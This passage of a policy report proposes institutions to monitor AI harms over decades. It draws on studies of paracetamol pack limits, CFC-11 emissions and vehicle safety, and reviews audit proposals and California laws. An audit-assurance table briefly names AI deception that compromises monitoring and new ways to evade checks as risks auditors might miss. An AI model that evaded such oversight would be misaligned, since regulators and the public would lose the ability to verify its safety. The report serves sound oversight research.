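In September 1998 the UK limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller that can fatally damage the liver in overdose, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Many overdoses are impulsive and involve whatever is in the house, so legislators hoped that smaller packs would save lives. The effect could be measured from registered deaths. Coroners establish the cause of death and the national statistics office keeps the records, so neither the makers nor the sellers of the drug control the count.

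Keith Hawton, a psychiatrist at the University of Oxford, led a series of studies that followed the effects of the law that reduced paracetamol pack sizes for over a decade. *Long Term Effect of Reduced Pack Sizes of Paracetamol on Poisoning Deaths and Liver Transplant Activity in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) used an interrupted time series of quarterly deaths from 1993 to 2009. After the law, there were on average 17 fewer deaths per quarter than the earlier trend predicted (95% interval 9 to 25), a reduction of 43%. Over the 45 quarters after the law, this adds up to 765 fewer deaths.

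They counted only deaths from paracetamol alone or with alcohol. This excluded most of the effect of a later measure, the withdrawal from 2005 of co-proxamol, a prescription painkiller that combined paracetamol with an opioid. Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning also fell, by 61%, but the number of transplants performed did not fall significantly.

People who could not get enough paracetamol might have turned to another drug or method. An earlier study by Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (2004) checked for this and found that overdoses of ibuprofen, another painkiller, had increased, but with little or no effect on deaths. Because some people had switched to a less dangerous drug, counting substitutions alone would have overstated how much of the benefit was lost. Suicides by other methods did not rise to offset the reduction in paracetamol deaths, and the overall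 suicide rate in England and Wales fell over the following decade.

That general fall is evidence against displacement, but it also supports the rival explanation that fewer people were attempting suicide by any means. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found that deaths from several other drugs, and suicides that did not involve poisoning, had declined in the same years. They concluded that the data could not show whether the law had caused the fall. Research in Scotland, where the law also applied, found no lasting benefit.

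The dispute is about how many people would have died without the law, and it could greatly change the estimate of lives saved. Suppose deaths from other drugs had fallen 25% below their earlier trend. If paracetamol deaths would have done the same without the law, the expected number would be about 30 a quarter instead of 40. The law would then have prevented about 7 deaths a quarter instead of 17, or roughly 320 over 45 quarters.

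Evidence about how the law worked supports Hawton's side. Large non-fatal overdoses of paracetamol fell by 20% in the second and third years after the law. A general decline in suicide would reduce the number of overdoses but would not obviously make them smaller. On balance the law probably saved lives, though the figure of 765 is less certain than its narrow statistical interval suggests. Researchers could not rule out the rival explanation even though they had a known date for the law, a complete register and 15 years between the law and the long-term study.

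### Finding a banned gas in the air

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One of them, CFC-11, was widely used to make insulating foam, and production for such uses was due to end worldwide by 2010. Governments report their own production to the treaty's secretariat, and by 2010 the reported total was close to zero.

Scientists had an independent check, because they had sampled the air at remote stations since the late 1970s. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys roughly 2% of CFC-11 each year, so they can calculate emissions from the change in concentration:

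emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and about 100,000 tonnes disappear each year. If the total falls by only 30,000 tonnes in a year, someone must have released about 70,000 tonnes.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11, but they were unlikely to have caused a sudden and lasting increase. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which placed the source in the north, and other pollutants arriving with the gas in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

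In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) then used weather models to trace spikes in the gas at stations in South Korea and Japan back to their source. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The rest could have come from regions too far from any station to be measured.

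China's authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their 2008–2012 average, and emissions from eastern China had fallen too. There is no comparison group, but the drop came soon after the discovery and in the region investigators had identified, so exposing the violation and enforcing the rules are the most plausible cause. The violation had lasted about six years before the first paper appeared.

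Scientists estimate the treaty's overall effect by simulating a world without it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) calculated that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. Nobody can observe that world, but scientists understand the chemistry well enough that the model is a reasonable substitute.

### The four fields compared

| Field | Observable and holder | How researchers estimated an effect | Result | Time taken |
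|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road safety | Crashes, held by police and government; equipment lists, held by carmakers | Cars with and without automatic braking, with a control crash for exposure | 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes | 4 years from the founding of PARTS to its first results |
| Medicines | Prescriptions and hospital stays, held by insurers and health systems | Users of one drug compared with similar users of another | Dabigatran: 66% less bleeding in the brain, 28% more in the gut | 2 years from approval to a first answer, 3½ to a better one |
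| Paracetamol packs | Causes of death, held by the national statistics office | Interrupted time series, with a check for other methods | 43% fewer deaths, cause disputed | 15 years from the law to the long-term study |
| Ozone treaty | Gas in the air, which anyone with the right instruments can measure | Emissions calculated from concentrations, then traced with wind models | 13,000 tonnes a year of unexpected emissions, later reversed | 6 years to detect the rise, 1 more to locate much of it |

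In all four fields, the companies whose products were studied did not control the evidence of harm. PARTS needed equipment lists from carmakers but got its crash records from the police. Similarly, an AI developer's logs could provide data on exposure and the dates of safeguards, while banks, hospitals or courts provided records of harm.

### How well each would fit AI

AI harms fall roughly into misuse (someone using a system to hurt others), accidents, and catastrophes. The ranking below is a judgement about how much of each field's method would still work for these harms.

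| Kind of harm | Best fit | Second | Third | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Paracetamol | Ozone | Medicines | Roads |
| Accidents | Roads | Medicines | Paracetamol | Ozone |
| Catastrophe | Ozone | Medicines | Roads | Paracetamol |

The paracetamol studies are a good model for studying AI misuse because they evaluated a restriction on one means of harm and checked whether people switched to others. A law requiring image generators to refuse to undress real people could be evaluated the same way, using data from police reports or regular surveys of victims. The design is weaker for fraud because a bank cannot tell which chatbot wrote a message, whereas a coroner can usually tell which drug killed someone.

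The ozone method comes second for misuse because it works against people who hide what they do. Its nearest equivalent is tracing public deepfakes to the model that made them, but this depends on watermarks or other marks that offenders can remove, whereas the CFC-11 molecule cannot be disguised. Sentinel's method requires following the same person from exposure to outcome, which a fraudster can prevent by using a false name. Road safety fits worst because drivers do not try to defeat their brakes. Its practice of pooling rivals' data would still be worth copying, since it would help reveal offenders who move between chatbots.

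If hospitals listed which chatbot and safeguards they used, a neutral body could study accidents by matching those lists with records of medication errors, much as PARTS matches vehicle equipment with crashes. It could also adapt PARTS's use of control crashes, which the equipment being studied should not affect. A filter that catches wrong doses should not affect how often the same chatbot books an appointment at the wrong time, so booking errors could indicate how much the chatbot is used when nobody will release usage figures. Researchers would first have to test this measure against real usage data, as PARTS tested control crashes against mileage.

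Sentinel's approach would be better than the road model for tracking slow effects on users' health, such as dependence or worsening depression, because it follows people over time. But unlike prescriptions, chatbot use does not appear in health records, so someone would have to link those records to chatbot usage data, with users' consent or under a law that allows it.

None of the methods in these four cases can show that a measure has made an AI catastrophe less likely. The road and paracetamol studies needed hundreds or thousands of deaths or crashes. The ozone case comes closest, because scientists knew from chemistry how much ozone a tonne of CFC-11 destroys, so they could monitor the cause of harm without waiting for the harm. Outsiders might monitor large data centres or chip purchases, but there is no comparable theory for estimating the probability of disaster from computing power.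 Reports of near misses might reveal new dangers, as side-effect reports do in medicine.

All four methods miss two other kinds of harm. The first is harm done with an open-weight model on a private computer, when the victim cannot tell that AI was involved. There is no usage record, and no register links the harm to AI. The second is a slow loss of trust in photographs or news, which a register cannot count because it has no agreed definition.

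Slow results would limit the usefulness of this kind of monitoring for AI. The PARTS study from August 2026 used crashes up to September 2023. That delay is tolerable for brakes, because cars from 2023 will be on the road for many years. But a chatbot developer may replace its model several times in that time, and the estimate would then describe a product that most people had stopped using.

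## Designing an institution that could monitor for decades

Researchers could study road deaths, medicines, paracetamol and CFC-11 because someone had been collecting the same data for years. An institution that did this for AI would have to outlast several governments and keep asking the same question while companies replaced their products. Most published proposals aim more narrowly to let outside bodies check whether AI companies meet safety requirements, but they include many of the parts a long-lived monitor would need.

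### Three proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify the safety claims of leading AI developers, using the companies' confidential information. Auditors would judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one product can mislead. For example, a company's public chatbot may have strong filters while its own staff use a version without them.

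Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At each higher level, auditors take less on trust.

| Level | Length of audit | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible when (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months | Problems in systems they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
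| 3 | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They say the costs are very uncertain. Even a level 4 audit would establish only that a company's claims are true. It could confirm that a chatbot refuses to help fraudsters, but the fraudsters may have switched to another chatbot.

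*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for these organizations (IVOs), which are licensed outside bodies that check whether AI systems meet stated safety requirements. It recommends that IVOs examine everyday uses, such as software that screens job applicants, as well as catastrophic risks. Each finding would apply only to the version and use that the IVO examined. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so findings would soon be out of date. A ten-year record needs a measure that still applies when models change, such as the number of people harmed.

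The third proposal is mainly about funding. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

### Compliance or harm

A mandate to check compliance is easier to write and enforce. Inspectors can find out within weeks whether a company runs the filter it promised, and a regulator can fine the company if it doesn't. Brundage and colleagues build mainly on this model, as do Kalkar and colleagues. But a company can comply fully with a rule that helps nobody or, as Laufer and colleagues proved possible, lowers safety.

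A mandate to measure harm avoids that weakness, but results take years and rarely identify the company responsible. Unlike a compliance auditor, who reports that a company broke the law, a harm monitor may report that the law itself didn't work. That could embarrass the government, so the monitor needs protection from ministers as well as from the industry.

Auditing safety measures and monitoring harm complement each other if separate bodies do them. Auditors can establish when a safety measure was running and for whom, and the monitor can establish whether harm changed. Without the audit, the monitor couldn't tell a measure that didn't work from one that companies had ignored.

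### Getting the data

A monitor can get data from companies by asking for it, negotiating a contract or using a legal power. Requests and contracts are quicker to arrange, but the company can refuse further requests or decline to renew the contract after an unwelcome report.

Kalkar and colleagues describe how a legal power to obtain data could work. Before testing begins, the IVO records a plan that lists the data it needs. A supervisory body checks that the request is proportionate. If the company objects, it must propose an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If data are still missing, the IVO can report that the evidence was insufficient, so the company doesn't pass by default.

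Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Otherwise, a company whose logs contain thousands of dangerous conversations might happily accept a verdict of "insufficient evidence". The exception for justified refusals is necessary because privacy law sometimes forbids a company to share data.

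The monitor's power to demand data has to cover suppliers too. Kalkar and colleagues cite a case in Michigan, where the state's auditor asked the unemployment agency for data from its algorithmic system. The agency relied on an outside developer to handle such requests and failed to provide credible, complete data on time.

Both proposals focus on data held by the companies that build or use AI. A harm monitor would also need records from police, hospitals and banks. The law could let the monitor query those records remotely, as the FDA does with health data through Sentinel.

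The monitor should also be able to run tests itself. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes from several countries. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, but nothing in the published record shows that it ran any of the models. An institute that only writes tasks may be unable to repeat the test when its partners lose interest.

### Who chooses and pays the monitor

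Companies now usually choose their assessors, and often pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous.

One remedy is to limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often consider an auditor's independence at risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Under a 10% limit, an auditor would need at least ten clients, but only a dozen or so companies develop the leading models. The limit would therefore work only for auditors with plenty of other business. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't depend on the audited company.

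Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company give the common fund 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million each. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate the assessors. However, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would start the fund, and the plan relies on companies to commit the money, so a company that disliked a report could stop contributing.

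Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises American financial auditors and collects fees from listed companies by law. A fund administrator would choose the IVO from competing bids. The company could object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay IVOs for completed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve would pay for repeat assessments, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto.

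This resembles the scheme that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. The main difference is that Kalkar and colleagues propose bids or rotation instead of a lottery. A lottery among qualified bidders would be closer to what Duflo and colleagues tested and would give the administrator less room for favouritism.

### Money that outlasts a government

A monitoring body funded by an annual vote can lose its budget the year after it embarrasses a minister. Collecting fees doesn't always prevent this. Under California's new law on AI auditors, registration fees go into a special fund, but the state agency can spend them only after the legislature approves.

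Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, is funded through a trust. Meta initially put in $130 million for six years and could not take it back. That protects the board from a sudden funding cut, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that it still relies on Meta for further payments. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, spreads the risk of relying on one funder by taking money from both the US government and carmakers, and it uses separate committees to choose the research and to review it.

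An endowment would offer the most protection. If investments earn 4% a year after inflation, a budget of $10 million a year requires an endowment of $250 million. But an endowed body is hard to correct if it becomes complacent, so it would need regular outside reviews.

A compulsory fee with a large reserve is probably the most practical way to fund the monitor. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay in advance and the law to set rules for refilling the reserve. A reserve covering four years of spending would let the monitor outlast one hostile government, but a determined legislature could still abolish it. The monitor should therefore deposit its definitions, questionnaires and anonymised data with institutions in several countries, so that another team could continue the series.

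### Publishing, investigating and punishing

Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the body that supervises IVOs. Regulators and courts would receive it if the company had to correct something. The public would get a short statement of the scope, result and limits of each evaluation, along with anonymous findings from many evaluations. Brundage and colleagues would also publish a summary or redacted version.

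A summary protects secrets, but readers can't use it to check an estimate. It can also reflect the company's wishes. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary of METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

A harm monitor can publish more than an auditor, because the number of victims in a year is not a trade secret. The law could set the publication date in advance and let companies ask an arbitrator to remove specific details. If the arbitrator hadn't decided by that date, the monitor would publish everything except the disputed details.

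Companies are more likely to hide problems from an investigator who can fine them. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations but can't punish anyone, and litigants can't use its reports in civil suits for damages. Kalkar and colleagues similarly leave regulators and courts to decide what an IVO's findings mean. But since regulators and courts could see the full report, a company might still be guarded with the IVO.

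A monitor that is separate from the regulator fails if nobody acts on its findings. In the United States, the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the National Transportation Safety Board sends the department. A similar duty for an AI regulator would make inaction visible without giving the monitor power to enforce its recommendations.

### Staff from the industry

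An assessor who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. California's AB 1405 bars AI auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company during its audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier versions also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final digest mentions neither waiting period, only a general ban on relationships that would impair an auditor's independence.

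Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move from an AI company to its auditor or from the auditor to the company. Lead auditors would hold no shares directly in the company they audit. Because few people have the necessary skills, the company's recent employees could still help as subcontractors with a narrow technical task.

Waiting periods don't prevent assessors from thinking like the people they assess. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found close social ties and similar views of AI risk among evaluators and developers' staff, which could create a "monoculture". A harm monitor could more easily avoid this because it needs mostly statisticians, epidemiologists and survey researchers, few of whom have worked for an AI developer.

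### What the law asks for

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), but doesn't require anyone to hire one. The assessed company may pay the IVO market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but not on whether harm decreased.

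Earlier drafts came closer to requiring an assessment of harm. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that they would have required an annual report on whether existing safety measures were adequate for "observed and potential risks". A California Assembly analysis describes another draft that covered assessments against "advanced safety standards" as well as audits of compliance with state law. Legislators dropped the annual report and the assessments against advanced standards, along with a rule under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case.

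The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling or conducting the audits it covers, and the public can report misconduct.

Kalkar and colleagues also summarise legislation from Illinois, Connecticut and Congress. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by financially independent auditors. Connecticut has a pilot scheme with up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce.

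In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Text | Status | Must companies undergo assessment? | What assessors examine | Evidence on harm outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed, criteria due by January 2028 | No | Risks of AI systems, controls needed to comply with state law | Not required |
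| California AB 1405 | Signed, registration compulsory from January 2029 | No | The law regulates auditors' conduct | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, audits start in 2028 | Yes, large frontier developers | Catastrophic-risk assessments | None mentioned |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted as a pilot | No | Risk and harm standards set by the state | Possible, depending on the standards |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed | Yes, the largest frontier developers | Whether companies are reducing catastrophic risks | None mentioned |
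| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Only by promise | Internal controls | None mentioned |

The entries for Illinois, Connecticut and Congress follow Kalkar and colleagues' summary, so the full texts may contain more. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, assessors would in practice have to examine controls and test results, because catastrophes are too rare to assess by counting them, even though the Act's test sounds like one of outcomes.

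### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is capture: the industry could gradually gain control of the body that monitors it. Pooled funding removes a single company's power over its assessor, but the whole industry still pays. Rotating the assessors helps, as do repeat assessments paid for from a protected budget. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest slipping simulated cases into assessors' normal work, so that a supervisor can see whether they miss problems. Two of the paper's authors organise a project that develops evaluation methods and might qualify for grants from the fund they propose, so legislators should also consult people with no such interest.

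Developers fear leaks, and Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. They suggest using company-owned devices and secure rooms, and splitting the work so that no assessor sees everything. Auditors at levels 3 and 4 would need these protections most. A harm monitor could do much of its work with totals and dates, which are of little use to a thief.

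Cost is a weaker objection. Even several million dollars a year is small for a company that spends tens of billions, but it could strain a small firm, so Kalkar and colleagues would charge fees on a sliding scale. The state would also have costs. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of California's register.

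A seal of approval can also make people trust an unsafe product. According to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public hearings, the California Chamber of Commerce called a draft of AB 1405 "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. The Chamber warned that a register would encourage audits of doubtful quality. Brundage and colleagues propose printing the level of assurance on every report and withdrawing a certificate when the system changes. These measures help expert readers, but the public may notice only that a product passed.

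The shortage of skilled assessors makes that problem worse, because a legal deadline may push companies to hire whoever is available. Kalkar and colleagues propose training, certificates for particular kinds of work, and requirements that grow stricter as methods improve. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists. Both solutions would take time, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

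### The case for voluntary arrangements

Voluntary schemes can start before anyone has agreed on standards. METR found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring without a law granting it access. A statute written at that time might have locked in immature methods for years. Koivula and Tlaie point to the origins of TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into a system that now covers cars and medical devices.

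Companies can also have commercial reasons to take part. Insurers could charge a company less if it passes a credible assessment, and governments could buy only from companies that pass one. Both incentives need little new bureaucracy, though Koivula and Tlaie think insurers would need clear liability laws.

These arguments are strong for developing audit methods but weaker for measuring harm over decades, because a company can withdraw just when its figures worsen. Kalkar and colleagues add that the White House accord could weaken independent verification by endorsing companies' right to choose their own evaluators.

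A legal duty would probably be popular. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards, even if they slowed development, and a Fathom poll in which 67% had a positive impression of IVOs. The Fathom result deserves more caution because the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill.

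Companies could go on testing audit methods through voluntary pilots while legislators give a harm monitor its legal powers and funding. The monitor would need to start early, because nobody can go back and measure harm in the years before a law.

### A ten-year plan for one ban

Suppose a country outside the EU bans AI services from editing pictures of real people into sexual images, starting in January 2029. The monitor begins work in 2027 and gives its final verdict in 2036. The numbers below are illustrative.

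The monitor counts a person as harmed if someone makes or shares an altered or generated image that recognisably shows them, without their consent, naked, in a sexual act, or in underwear or swimwear they were not wearing. The definition covers images made with any software, since victims rarely know which tool someone used. The monitor counts people rather than images because one image can spread to thousands of sites. It decides difficult cases in advance. For example, an edit that puts someone in a leotard counts if it makes the picture sexual, and edits that remove a hijab are counted separately.

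For the outside register, the national statistics office asks a random sample of people aged 13 to 24 every January whether this happened to them in the previous calendar year, always in the same words. It asks the same question in a group of four similar countries without a ban, so that if one of them passes a ban, the others can still be used for comparison. The sample at home and the sample across the comparison group each have 20,000 people for each of the two years before the ban, and 10,000 for each of the seven years after.

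Some victims never learn that an image exists, and publicity about the ban may lead more of them to find out. To measure whether the share of victims who know has changed, the monitor could search public websites for altered pictures of adult volunteers on both sides, though it would miss images that stay private.

**Exposure data.** The law requires each service to report its monthly number of users and image edits, by country and model version, and the date of every change to its safeguards. These figures help explain the result, but the verdict doesn't depend on them, so a company could not stop the study by withholding its data.

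Each month the monitor draws 1,000 image requests at random from each large service's logs, including requests that the service didn't flag. Two reviewers grade them separately in a secure room. Any that show children go to the staff of a hotline that has legal permission to handle abuse images. The services submit daily fingerprints of their logs to guard against deletions.

**Displacement.** The survey counts victims of every tool, so harm that moves to a small app or an open model stays in the total. The monitor also sends identical test requests, using pictures of consenting adults, to large and small services from inside and outside the country. The logs and the survey together give a rough estimate of how much harm moved. If the services blocked 80% of harmful edits but victims fell by only 40%, then

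share displaced = 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 50%

This assumes that the banned services accounted for all the harm before the ban, that each edit does equal harm, and that nothing else changed the number of victims.

The monitor publishes its plan before the first interview and dates any later change. It analyses the results in 2031, using the first two years of the ban, and again in 2036, using all seven. The second analysis shows whether offenders have found ways around the ban. Each analysis uses a 97.5% interval, which keeps the total risk of error across the two to about 5%. A second team, paid from a protected reserve, repeats both analyses.

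Before the ban starts, legislators decide that it will have failed unless it cuts the number of victims by at least a quarter. If 2% of young people were victims each year beforehand, that is a net fall of 0.5 percentage points. The net fall is the fall in the country with the ban minus the fall in the comparison group.

- The ban fails if the whole interval lies below 0.5 points.
- It succeeds if the interval lies entirely above zero and reaches 0.5 points or more.
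- Any other result is inconclusive.

With these samples, the margin of error is about 0.38 points in 2031 and 0.28 in 2036. A survey that interviewed several people from the same school or household would need more interviews for the same precision. The whole study takes 220,000 interviews, which at an assumed $50 each would cost $11 million over ten years. That is $1.1 million a year, about the cost of one level 2 audit.

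The comparison would be misleading if companies responded to the ban by removing the feature everywhere. Victims would become rarer in the comparison countries too, so a successful ban would look ineffective. The plan therefore specifies in advance that the verdict will be "inconclusive" if the regular test requests show that the main services have started refusing such edits in both places.

Otherwise, the final analysis might produce any of these results:

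| Victims a year, with the ban | Victims a year, comparison group | Net fall, in percentage points | Verdict in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% → 1.4% | 2.0% → 2.2% | 0.80 (0.53 to 1.07) | Success |
| 2.0% → 1.7% | 2.0% → 1.95% | 0.25 (−0.02 to 0.52) | Inconclusive |
| 2.0% → 1.6% | 2.0% → 1.5% | −0.10 (−0.37 to 0.17) | Failure |

The ban in the last row failed. The rate of victimization fell by a fifth after it, but fell by at least as much in countries that had no ban. Auditors might still have found every large service obeying it.
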